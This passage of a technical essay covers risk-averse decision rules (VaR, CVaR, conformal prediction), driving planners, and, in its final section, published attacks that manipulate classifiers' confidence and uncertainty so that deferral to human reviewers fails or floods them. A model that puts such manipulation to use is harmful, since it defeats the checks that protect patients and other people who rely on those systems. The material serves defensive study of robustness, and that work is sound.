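One answer is to measure vacuity, a lack of evidence, separately from dissonance, a conflict between pieces of evidence, as in work described by Gao and colleagues. They also describe methods that train the network to give low counts to unfamiliar examples. This helps only if those examples resemble the inputs the network later receives.

Evidential networks can also be defended on practical grounds. Deferral doesn't require their counts to be literal tallies, as long as the counts rank doubtful cases above safe ones and someone checks the resulting probabilities against outcomes. An evidential network needs only one pass, whereas an ensemble has to run several networks. That is an advantage in a car that decides every 0.2 seconds. It matters much less in a clinic that can wait a minute, and the ranking tests by Rabanser and Papernot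 support averaging several networks.

Neither defence protects against deliberate manipulation. The learned priors have little influence once the evidence counts are high, so an attacker who can raise the evidence for a wrong label also removes most of the protection against high-loss errors. Sensoy and colleagues say that earlier work found evidential networks robust to traditional attacks, but warn that specialised attacks on the uncertainty estimate could severely affect any classifier of this type. They list adversarial robustness as a requirement for future work.

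## Risk-averse decision rules

The expected-loss rule treats a 1% chance of losing 50 and a certain loss of 0.5 as equally bad. A risk-averse rule weights the worst outcomes by more than their probabilities. Common versions use value at risk (VaR), conditional value at risk (CVaR), or the worst case over a set of plausible states. In the tumour example, where a missed cancer has a loss of 50 and a needless biopsy a loss of 1, these rules can lead to different decisions from the expected-loss rule and from each other, even when the clinic cannot defer.

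### VaR and CVaR

VaR is the loss that an action does not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Write L for the loss and α for the remaining probability, here 5%. Then

VaR = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose a lesion has a 4% chance of being malignant. Discharge has a 96% chance of a loss of 0, so its 95% VaR is 0. Biopsy has a 96% chance of a loss of 1, so its VaR is 1. A clinic that minimises VaR therefore discharges the patient, although the expected loss is 2.00 for discharge and only 0.96 for biopsy. The 4% chance of a missed cancer falls within the 5% that VaR leaves out, so the clinic would make the same choice even if a miss had a loss of 5,000.

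CVaR is the average loss over that worst 5%. For a lesion with a 1% chance of being malignant, the worst 5% of outcomes after discharge are the 1% with a missed cancer and another 4% with no loss. Their average is (1% × 50 + 4% × 0) / 5% = 10. After a biopsy, every outcome in the worst 5% is a needless procedure with a loss of 1, so the average is 1. A clinic that minimises CVaR therefore does the biopsy, while one that minimises expected loss discharges the patient, because the expected loss is 0.50 for discharge and 0.99 for biopsy.

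| Probability of cancer | Expected loss | VaR at 95% | CVaR over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Discharge (0.03 against 1.00) | Discharge (0 against 1) | Discharge (0.5 against 1) |
| 1% | Discharge (0.50 against 0.99) | Discharge (0 against 1) | Biopsy (10 against 1) |
| 4% | Biopsy (2.00 against 0.96) | Discharge (0 against 1) | Biopsy (40 against 1) |
| 6% | Biopsy (3.00 against 0.94) | Biopsy (50 against 1) | Biopsy (50 against 1) |

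*In each cell, the first number is for discharge and the second for biopsy.*

The threshold for a biopsy is about 2% under expected loss and, at the 95% level, 5% under VaR and 0.1% under CVaR. The VaR threshold is α whatever the size of the losses, so in this example VaR is less cautious than expected loss at the 95% level and more cautious at the 99% level.

For a small α, the CVaR threshold is α × C_FP / C_FN, which in the biopsy example is 0.05 × 1/50, or 0.1%. An expected-loss rule would have the same threshold if a miss were 999 times as bad as a needless biopsy. With two actions and two states, minimising CVaR over the worst 5% therefore has the same effect as multiplying the cost of a miss by about 20. In the pedestrian example, it lowers the braking threshold from about 0.1% to 0.005%.

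Some papers define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This works for quantities that vary smoothly, such as distances, but not in the tumour example. The VaR of discharge at 1% is 0, and no loss is below 0, so the definition would return the ordinary average of 0.50. A more general formula is

CVaR = the minimum over ℓ of [ℓ + E(max(L − ℓ, 0)) / α].

For the lesion at 1%, the minimum is at ℓ = 0 and equals 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. Because the formula is a minimisation, a planner can include it in its search for a path, as the obstacle-avoidance controller in *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) does.

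In a simulated pursuit task in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), entering a danger zone earns 10 points with a probability of 90% and loses 90 points with a probability of 10%. The average is zero, so minimising expected cost does not penalise entering. CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes counts entry as a loss of 90, whereas VaR at 90% would count it as a gain of 10 and favour entering.

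### Conformal prediction

The most cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the tumour example, the worst loss is 50 for discharge and 1 for biopsy, so the clinic would biopsy everyone. One can make this rule usable by considering only the states in a prediction set, which contains the true label with a stated probability.

Conformal prediction can build these sets from the scores of any classifier. Its most common form has four steps.

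1. Set aside n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each case an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Sort the error scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, calculate the error score that each possible label would have, and include every label whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

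With 999 cases and an α of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest error score. If the new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated. If the cut-off is 0.80, each set includes every label to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 20%. A lesion with a 30% predicted probability of malignancy gets the set {benign, malignant}, and one with 4% gets {benign}.

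The coverage guarantee is an average over patients and does not apply to each patient or each disease. In a screening clinic where 1% of patients have cancer, predicting the set {benign} for everyone gives 99% coverage but misses every cancer.

### Why prediction sets suit an agent who minimises VaR

A prediction set does not show how likely each label is, so an agent with only the set can't calculate an expected loss. It can instead use a max-min rule, which chooses the action with the highest minimum utility over the set, or equivalently the smallest maximum loss. Under this rule, the clinic does a biopsy when the set is {benign, malignant} and discharges the patient when it is {benign}.

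Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that this combination is optimal for an agent who cares about VaR. Simeone gives a short version of the argument for a single patient whose probabilities are known. If a set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95%, an action's loss stays at or below its worst loss in the set at least 95% of the time, so its VaR can't exceed that worst loss. Conversely, for the action with the lowest VaR, the states in which its loss doesn't exceed that VaR form a set with a probability of at least 95%, by the definition of VaR. The max-min rule applied to this set picks an action with an equally low VaR, so an agent given the set can discard the probabilities without doing worse.

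In practice nobody knows the true probabilities for each patient, so Kiyani and colleagues use a guarantee that holds on average. Their policy gives each patient x an action a(x) and a certificate ν(x), which is a promised minimum utility. The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible, subject to

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the utility and Y the true label. They prove that max-min over well-designed prediction sets solves this problem. For an agent given only a set with the stated coverage, they also prove that no other rule has a better guarantee against the least favourable population, provided α is below 50%.

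### Risk-Averse Calibration

Ordinary conformal sets are built without the utilities, so they may use some of their coverage on labels that make little difference to the decision. Risk-Averse Calibration, the algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues derived from their proofs, uses the utilities.

1. For each patient and each possible coverage level t, it uses the classifier's probabilities to find the utility that each action reaches with a probability of at least t. It keeps the action for which this utility is highest.
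2. It chooses each patient's coverage level by maximising that utility plus β × t. The number β is a reward for coverage and is the same for every patient.
3. It forms the set of all labels for which the chosen action reaches the guaranteed utility.
4. It finds the smallest β for which these sets contain the true label in at least a share 1 − α of the labelled cases set aside. It repeats this for each label that the new patient might have, counting the patient as one more case, and keeps the labels that pass.
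5. It applies the max-min rule to the final set to get the action and the certificate.

For a patient in the tumour example whose risk p is below 50%, the set {benign} has coverage of 1 − p and allows a discharge with a guaranteed loss of 0. Adding "malignant" raises the coverage by p, but it changes the action to a biopsy and raises the guaranteed loss to 1. The algorithm adds it if β × p is greater than 1, so it recommends a biopsy when the risk exceeds 1/β. It sets β so that cancers are missed in no more than about 5% of all patients.

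A 5% limit is too loose for this clinic. If 4% of its patients have cancer and none scores above 50%, the limit lets the algorithm discharge everyone, at an average loss of 2.00. As with VaR, the decision would be the same if a miss were 5,000 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so a clinic has to account for how bad a miss is when it chooses α.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public collection of chest X-rays in four classes. They trained a standard image classifier on 70% of the images, used 10% for calibration and tested on the remaining 20%. They used AI to help draw up utilities for the four possible actions.

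| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

A policy that recalibrated the classifier and then maximised expected utility took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α at 2%, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this share to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%. Risk-Averse Calibration also had higher average utility than three methods that applied the max-min rule to other conformal sets.

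The improvement depends heavily on the utilities. Testing a healthy person instead of taking no action lowers utility by 6 points, and taking no action instead of testing a patient with COVID-19 lowers it by 8. If a patient can only be healthy or have COVID-19, an agent maximising expected utility takes no action until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. If the utilities had treated an untreated infection as 50 times as bad as a needless test, the expected-utility policy would have missed far fewer patients.

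The classifier must also have been poor at recognising COVID-19. With these utilities, taking no action has the highest expected utility only if the probability of normal lungs is at least 54%. The recalibrated scores for normal lungs were therefore at least that high for most of the patients with COVID-19. The experiment shows that a risk-averse rule can compensate for weak scores and mild penalties, but a clinic could also correct the penalties directly.

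A second experiment tested the algorithm on film recommendations. With α at 5%, it recommended 75% fewer films that the user disliked, but average utility fell by 15%, a larger loss than in the first experiment.

### Guarantees for each action and losses outside the set

A guarantee that holds on average across all patients can still allow a dangerous action. Suppose a clinic biopsies 900 patients and discharges 100, of whom 40 have cancer. The policy meets a 95% guarantee because only 4% of all 1,000 patients have a worse outcome than the clinic promised, even though 40% of the discharged patients have cancer.

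Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately among the patients who receive each action. This is harder because adjusting the prediction sets can change who is discharged, and therefore the group in which the guarantee must hold. Their method produces policies that meet the stricter requirement, but they don't prove that these are the best such policies. In tests that included medical diagnosis, the method substantially reduced the error rate for each action while keeping utility competitive.

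Even this guarantee would let the clinic discharge a group in which 4% have cancer. The remaining problem is that the max-min rule takes no account of losses outside the prediction set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimise the highest expected loss that is consistent with the set's coverage. If ℓ_in is an action's worst loss inside the set and ℓ_out its worst loss outside, this is

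ℓ_in + α × max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0).

For a patient with the set {benign} and an α of 5%, the result is 0 + 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for discharge and 1 for biopsy, so the clinic does the biopsy. With an α of 1%, the result for discharge falls to 0.5, and discharge is the better choice. The two actions are equal at an α of 2%, close to the ordinary decision threshold, because the rule again includes the size of the loss from a miss.

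Wang and Dobriban's proof assumes that the stated coverage holds for every patient, a guarantee that conformal prediction can't generally provide. They apply the rule to sets with average coverage and report fewer critical mistakes than with max-min, especially when errors outside the set cause large losses.

### Planning for hostile road users

A car's planner faces many possible futures instead of two states. It usually samples some of them from a prediction model and scores each candidate path against the samples. *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for mobile robots, explains the appeal of combining these scores with CVaR. An average can hide a rare but dangerous future, while considering only the worst sample can make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour because of one improbable or noisy prediction. CVaR averages the scores from several of the worst samples, so no single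 sample determines the result.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) compares these decision rules in simulated traffic. Its scenarios involve people who break traffic rules, such as pedestrians who step into the road and drivers who run red lights. Prediction models underestimate how likely such behaviour is because it is rare in their training data.

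Their own planner minimises expected cost but changes the predictions used to calculate it. It samples ten futures for each candidate path. Two are normal, and for the other eight the planner steers the prediction model towards fairly realistic movements that bring another road user close to the car's path.

The other planners used only normal predictions, and the CVaR planner averaged over the worst half of them. Scores in the table are out of 100. A run scores zero if the car is at fault in a collision, makes too little progress or leaves the drivable area.

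| Planner | All scenarios | Pedestrian runs across | Pedestrian walks slowly | Driver runs a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Worst case | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 |
| Expected cost, mixed predictions | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 87.2 |

*The two pedestrian columns are for scenes with no other vehicles. The overall score also includes scenes with several vehicles.*

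The worst-case planner performed by far the best when the pedestrian ran, because it slowed down early. When the pedestrian walked slowly, the right response was to speed up slightly and pass before they reached the lane. Excessive caution caused a collision in this scene, because a car that slowed down met the pedestrian in its lane with too little room to stop.

Planning only for hostile behaviour also did badly. When Zhao and Soatto made all ten predictions adversarial, the average score for the two pedestrian scenes fell from 87.1 to 62.1. The planner that used only normal predictions scored 79.6.

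These results suggest that a car can become safer by predicting rare behaviour more realistically, without a risk-averse rule. Uber's software in Tempe didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and a risk-averse rule could not have made up for that. However, the 80% share of adversarial predictions is a design choice, not an estimate of how often people behave this way. Zhao and Soatto also didn't test CVaR with the mixed predictions, so the comparison doesn't show which rule is better when both use the same predictions. They chose hostile scenarios because all the baselines scored between 91 and 92 on the usual benchmark, which means the choice of rule made little difference in ordinary traffic.

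Hostile behaviour is a different problem from deceived perception. When a pedestrian runs into the road, the car can detect them, and the planner is uncertain only about where they will go. If an attacker hides the pedestrian from the detector, none of the sampled futures contains them, so CVaR averages over the worst futures in a set that omits the pedestrian.

### CVaR planners in 2026

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples ten joint futures for the surrounding vehicles. For each future, it calculates how far the car would intrude on a minimum safe distance at selected moments over the next five seconds. It then penalises the average intrusion over the worst 10% of futures, alongside terms for speed and comfort.

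In 100 simulated scenes from Waymo's driving data, a car using the new planner finished without colliding or leaving its route 96% of the time, compared with 67% for a planner that used only the single best prediction. On another dataset, Argoverse 2, the new planner had no advantage (92% versus 93%). The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

CVaR may not explain much of the gain on the Waymo scenes. The worst 10% of ten sampled futures is a single future, so at each moment the planner was using the worst case among its samples. When Meng and colleagues replaced the learned predictions with one simple forecast, which has no tail to average, the success rate was still 91%. Starting the planner without an initial path from the neural network reduced the success rate to 66%. They did not test the same system with expected cost in place of CVaR.

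*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy to maximise its average return over the worst quarter of outcomes, and adds a safety filter that becomes stricter when the policy is uncertain. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, 4.5% of runs ended in a collision or traffic violation, compared with 14.6% for a baseline without these features. The more cautious policy was also slower, averaging 7.3 metres per second compared with the baseline's 8.3. The car got stuck in 3.2% of runs, compared with 4.6% for the baseline and 42% for another method that switches to a backup policy when the estimated risk crosses a fixed threshold.

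A planner can also become less cautious as it learns more. In *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), the car estimates its clearance from another vehicle and averages the lowest portion of the possible values. If the clearance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average over the worst 5% is about 0.9 metres. The planner compares this figure with a required minimum plus a buffer, and this buffer shrinks as the other driver's behaviour becomes clearer.

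CVaR alone guarantees nothing about real traffic, because the sampled futures may be wrong. Chang and Ahmed (2026) therefore combined it with conformal prediction in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*. They measured how far the predicted clearance exceeded the actual clearance in 150 recorded drives and used the results to set a correction for new drives. With a 90% target, predictions based on a single forecast needed a correction of 1.43 metres, while those based on CVaR needed 0.03 metres. As a result, the share of paths the method could certify as collision-free rose from 68.7% to 87.3%.

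In 150 other drives, the certified bounds held at least 93% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new drives resemble the calibration drives, and an attacker can make them differ. It also covers only a single planned path, and Chang and Ahmed do not claim it for a car that replans repeatedly.

### When caution is worth its price

For 1,000 patients with a 1% risk of cancer, the CVaR rule leads to 990 needless biopsies and finds ten cancers. The total loss is 990, compared with 500 if the clinic discharges everyone. At its threshold of 0.1%, the rule allows 999 needless biopsies to find one cancer. The Dutch screening programme's recall rate suits someone who would accept about 18 to 35 false recalls to find one cancer. A car with a braking threshold of one in 20,000 would make thousands of needless stops for each pedestrian it protected, and each stop carries some risk of a collision from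 behind.

If the loss matrix already reflects how bad a missed cancer is, multiplying that loss by 20 counts the harm twice. Someone who thinks a loss of 50 is too low can raise it openly, and patients and doctors can debate the number. The choice of α is harder to discuss because its effect depends on the rule. Reducing α from 5% to 1% lowers the VaR threshold from 5% to 1% and the CVaR threshold from 0.1% to 0.02%.

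Whether a clinic needs a risk-averse rule also depends on whether it is concerned about the worst outcome for each patient or the worst total loss across its patients. Total loss varies less, relative to its average, when there are many independent cases. If the 1,000 patients' cancers are independent, discharging everyone misses ten cancers on average and about 17 in the worst 5% of such groups. Even then the loss is about 850, which is less than the loss from biopsying everyone. A clinic that applied CVaR to the group's total loss would therefore discharge these patients, as it would under expected loss.

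The case for risk aversion is stronger when many errors can happen together. A faulty scanner, a software update or an attack can lower the scores of hundreds of patients at once, so the losses no longer average out. A fleet of cars running the same software has the same weakness. CVaR applied to the total loss can account for such events only if someone includes them among the possible outcomes and gives them a probability.

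Risk aversion can also provide a margin for error in the scores. If a group of patients is scored at a 1% risk of cancer when 4% have it, a clinic using the CVaR rule biopsies them anyway and avoids the regret of 1.04 per patient that the expected-loss rule would cause. A clinic using VaR at 95% has no such margin, because it would discharge patients at both 1% and 4%. CVaR's margin is the same for every patient, however reliable the score, so a clinic using it also performs needless biopsies where the scores were right.

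## Attacks on a classifier's label and confidence

A cautious rule tolerates some error in the score, but an attacker can try to cause an error large enough to change the decision. In the tumour example, where a missed cancer has a loss of 50 and a needless biopsy a loss of 1, the clinic biopsies a lesion with a score of 30% even though its most probable label is "benign". An attacker can get that patient sent home without changing the label, by making the classifier much more confident that the lesion is benign.

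### What the attacker gains

Suppose the clinic can also ask for a second reading, which has a loss of 0.3 and always settles the diagnosis. As calculated earlier, the clinic then discharges patients who score below 0.6%, biopsies those above 70%, and sends everyone in between to the second reader. The table lists four attacks on this clinic.

| Attack | True condition | Score before | Score after | Action after the attack | Loss |
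|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Cancer | 80% | 40% | Second reading | 0.3 |
| Confident wrong label | Cancer | 80% | 0.3% | Discharge | 50 |
| Correct label made doubtful | No cancer | 0.2% | 4% | Second reading | 0.3 |
| Flood of deferrals | 500 patients, nearly all healthy | 0.2% | 1% | 500 extra second readings | 150 |

The first attack changes the most probable label from "malignant" to "benign" but achieves almost nothing, because the second reader finds the cancer. It would have succeeded against a clinic that acted on the most probable label alone. To get past the second reader, the attacker has to make the wrong label look nearly certain.

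*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) divides confidence attacks into two kinds, both of which can leave the label unchanged. An overconfidence attack lowers the model's uncertainty estimate, so that people or software trust predictions they should check. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that doctors spend time on cases the model could have handled or stop using the model altogether.

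### Wrong answers with the highest confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the confidence of image classifiers without changing the labels they predicted. If the classifier was right about an image, the attack moved the image closer to the boundary between classes, which lowered the confidence. If the classifier was wrong, the attack moved the image away from the boundary, which raised the confidence. Accuracy stayed the same, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

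They tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The next table gives results for an attacker who can see only the labels the target returns and computes the changes using other networks. No colour value changed by more than 0.5% of its range. Selective risk is again the error rate among the images the classifier decides itself, here averaged over all levels of coverage. If confidence carried no information, this average would equal the error rate on all images.

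| Classifier | Error rate on all images | Average selective risk, no attack | Average selective risk, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Five ResNet50 networks, averaged | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% |

For both ResNet50 rows, deferring the least confident cases would have raised the error rate. The attack worked best on ResNet50 partly because the attacker's own networks had the same design. Confidence remained slightly informative for EfficientNet and MobileNet. When Galil and El-Yaniv allowed changes ten times as large, confidence ranked cases worse than a random ordering for all five single networks they tested.

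When the attacker had full knowledge of EfficientNet, the smaller changes were enough to reverse its confidence ranking almost completely. Nearly all of the most confident 20% of its predictions were wrong. The paper's introduction gives an error rate of about 20% for the most confident predictions, but the risk-coverage curve supports the higher figure. Average selective risk rose to 55.3%, close to the maximum of about 55.8% for a network with this error rate.

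Training a network to defer did not protect it from attack. SelectiveNet has a separate output that selects which cases to accept. One version, tested on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, accepted 78% of the images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Under attack, its error rate on the same share of images rose to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all images, so accepting every misclassified image would give an error rate of 8.30%. The deferred images therefore contained almost no errors for a human reviewer to correct.

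The full attack has limited use on a large scale because the attacker must know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a different, accurate model could supply this information. An attacker who only wants to change confidence scores in one direction doesn't need it. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every approval, and someone trying to cause missed cancers could raise the confidence of every "benign" prediction.

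### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are two common ways to estimate uncertainty. Both compare several predictions for the same image, and the uncertainty is high if the predictions disagree. An ensemble's predictions come from separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times and switches off random parts of it on each pass.

An attacker can lower a classifier's stated uncertainty by making its predictions for an input agree. Ledda and colleagues tested several such attacks on CIFAR-10, assuming full knowledge of the model. The most effective one pushed all predictions towards the class the model already favoured. This also raised the average probability of that class, so both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates fell, and accuracy did not decline.

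In one experiment, researchers mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from a dataset the models had not trained on. Before the attack, the models gave the unfamiliar images higher uncertainty and rejected them first. As the attack changed the unfamiliar images more, the models began to reject the familiar images first. In a clinic that refers rejected scans to doctors, such an attack would send them ordinary scans and leave the unfamiliar ones to the classifier.

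Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they compared. With the largest changes, the variance among an ensemble's predictions fell to about one millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv, however, found that ensembles resisted attack better than a single network, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones. These findings are compatible because Ledda and colleagues measured how far the stated uncertainty fell relative to dropout, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. An ensemble's confidence may separate them better than a single network's and still fail against a determined attacker, as it did in both studies.

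### The hope that attacked inputs look uncertain

If a model were uncertain about attacked images, a clinic that deferred uncertain cases would catch them without any special defence. That uncertainty was plausible because attacked images do not come from the population the model learned from, and a model that recognises unfamiliar inputs should be unsure about them.

Early results seemed to show that a classifier's uncertainty could reveal attacks. Ledda and colleagues describe a detector based on dropout that caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean ones. Other researchers then designed an adaptive attack, one made with knowledge of the defence. It aimed for both a wrong label and low uncertainty, and bypassed the detector 98% of the time. The attack had to change the images notably more, so the detector did make it harder.

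The path of an attack helps explain both results. To turn a score of 80% for "malignant" into a confident "benign", the attacker has to move it through 50%, where a two-class model is least certain. If the attack stops as soon as the label changes, the image is still in this uncertain region and a detector can find it, but if the attack continues, the uncertainty becomes low again. In tests by Ledda and colleagues, uncertainty first rose and then steadily fell as the attack went on.

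Several studies had reported that Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each internal weight instead of a single value, resisted attacks or exposed them through high uncertainty. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code behind these claims and found errors in the tests. In one case, the software converted the network's outputs into probabilities twice, and numerical overflow left the attack with no indication of how to change many of the images. Correcting the test lowered one network's accuracy on attacked images of handwritten digits from the reported 97.0% to 2.19%.

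They then tested detection themselves by mixing equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejecting the most uncertain ones first, and averaging the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

| Bayesian method and images | One-step attack on the label | Repeated attack on the label | Repeated attack on label and uncertainty |
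|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, digits | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, clothing | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Function-space variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The one-step attack changes the image once, while the repeated attack improves its change over many steps. If a researcher tried only the one-step attack, uncertainty would appear to expose attacks quite well, partly because this attack is so weak that the networks still classified many of the attacked images correctly.

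The repeated attack defeated detection on CIFAR-10 even when it targeted only the label. The networks assigned such high confidence to their wrong answers that rejecting the least certain inputs removed clean images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact of the methods, still did somewhat better than random rejection on digits, but it is practical only for small networks. These results show that Bayesian uncertainty is not a dependable way to detect attacks, though it can still provide some signal.

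More recent results also depend on the model and the attack. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that standard attacks caused a landmine classifier to make errors but also considerably raised its dropout uncertainty. Those attacks targeted the label, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty would still rise if an attack targeted it as well. By contrast, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three different attacks made CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, both less accurate and less uncertain on most of 16 datasets.

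Training on attacked images preserves some of confidence's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a network trained this way classified 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 54% of attacked ones. Under attack, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 87% to 78%. The average selective risk rose from 3.4% to 23.6%, partly because the network made more errors and partly because its confidence separated them less well from right answers. The attack in this test targeted the label. Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave little protection against their own attack on confidence.

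### Evidence counts under attack

In an evidential network, an attack that raises the evidence count for a wrong label changes the probability and also hides how uncertain the prediction should be. Suppose a lesion has evidence of 5 for "malignant" and 13 for "benign". With the usual 1 added to each count, the probability of cancer is 6/20, or 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an attacker raises the benign count to 1,193, the probability falls to 0.5% and the standard deviation to 0.2 points, and the clinic discharges the patient without a second reading.

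*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four models of this family, all of which predict a Dirichlet distribution. EvNet is an earlier version of the evidential network described above. The others differ mainly in training: PriorNet learns from examples of unfamiliar data, DDNet learns to imitate an ensemble, and PostNet estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data.

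The researchers first attacked the models' predicted labels and checked whether the models' uncertainty could separate attacked images from clean ones. The table gives the models' detection scores on CIFAR-10 for three sizes of change to the images. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, random guessing scores about 50, and the lowest possible score is about 31.

| Model | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 | Change of 4.0 |
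|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 66.9 | 42.1 | 31.2 |
| PriorNet | 56.0 | 55.6 | 35.4 |
| DDNet | 60.5 | 57.3 | 31.4 |
| EvNet | 46.9 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

The detection scores fell as the changes grew, although one would expect larger changes to be easier to detect. With the largest changes, PostNet and DDNet gave nearly every attacked image a lower uncertainty than the clean ones. At every size of change, EvNet did slightly worse than guessing. PostNet and DDNet detected weaker, one-step attacks more easily, as in the later tests of Bayesian networks.

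PostNet did much better on sensor readings from an electric drive, with a detection score of 99.0 for the largest changes. Those readings have no fixed limits, so a large change can take them far from the training data. PostNet estimates how common an input is, and this estimate works better on such data. Uncertainty estimates may therefore detect an attack that makes large changes to laboratory values, even if they fail on scans.

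Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty estimates directly. Without an attack, EvNet scored 80.3 at telling CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. Making the CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar lowered the score to 21.7, and making the house numbers look familiar lowered it to 34.6. Both attacks used changes of size 0.5.

### Doubtful answers and overloaded reviewers

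Underconfidence attacks do less harm per patient than missed cancers, but they can affect many patients at once. In the clinic described earlier, 500 of the 1,000 patients score 0.2%, 300 score 1%, 150 score 4% and 50 score 80%. The clinic sends the 450 patients at 1% and 4% for a second reading, and its total loss is 195. If an attacker raises the 500 lowest scores from 0.2% to 1%, the clinic sends 950 patients for a second reading. Its loss then rises to 295, assuming it can read them all.

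The harm is greater if the radiologists have time for only 450 readings. If they choose among the 950 patients at random and the clinic follows the classifier for the rest, the total loss is about 326. With no second readings it would be 354, so the flood removes most of the benefit of deferral. It also causes missed cancers among patients whose scores the attacker did not change. Three of the 300 patients who originally scored 1% have cancer, and on average 1.6 of the three now go home without a second reading. Reading the patients at 4% first would limit the total loss to about 270, but the attacker could respond by raising the healthy patients' scores to 4% as well.

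These figures hold only if the readers work as accurately as before, and tired or hurried readers would probably make more mistakes. Ledda and colleagues left underconfidence attacks to future work. The experiments on raising uncertainty mostly measure the model's scores, not the effect on human reviewers.

Attackers may find it easier to raise a model's uncertainty than to lower it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacked a Bayesian network that assigned higher uncertainty to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Small changes to the images nearly erased this difference, but raising the uncertainty of familiar images was easier than lowering that of unfamiliar ones.

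*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, such as accounts in a payment network. For example, a fraudster could link their account to both honest and fraudulent accounts to lower the model's fraud score from 99% to 60%. The label would still be "fraud", but the score may be too low for the bank to block the account automatically, so an employee would have to investigate. In a test on 100 targets, the paper's attack lowered confidence by an average of 36 percentage points without changing any label.

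Dang and colleagues calculate how badly an ideal attack could damage calibration. With K classes, an attacker who must keep the label can lower the model's confidence to just above 1/K. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then

accuracy − 1/K.

If an attack lowered every confidence to 10%, a model with 10 classes and 90% accuracy would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.80. A more accurate model would have a higher ECE, because more of its low-confidence answers would be correct. The paper claims that overconfidence attacks also produce a higher ECE in more accurate models, but this does not hold for the usual definition of ECE. If every answer has a confidence of 100%, the ECE is 1 − accuracy, which shrinks as the model improves.

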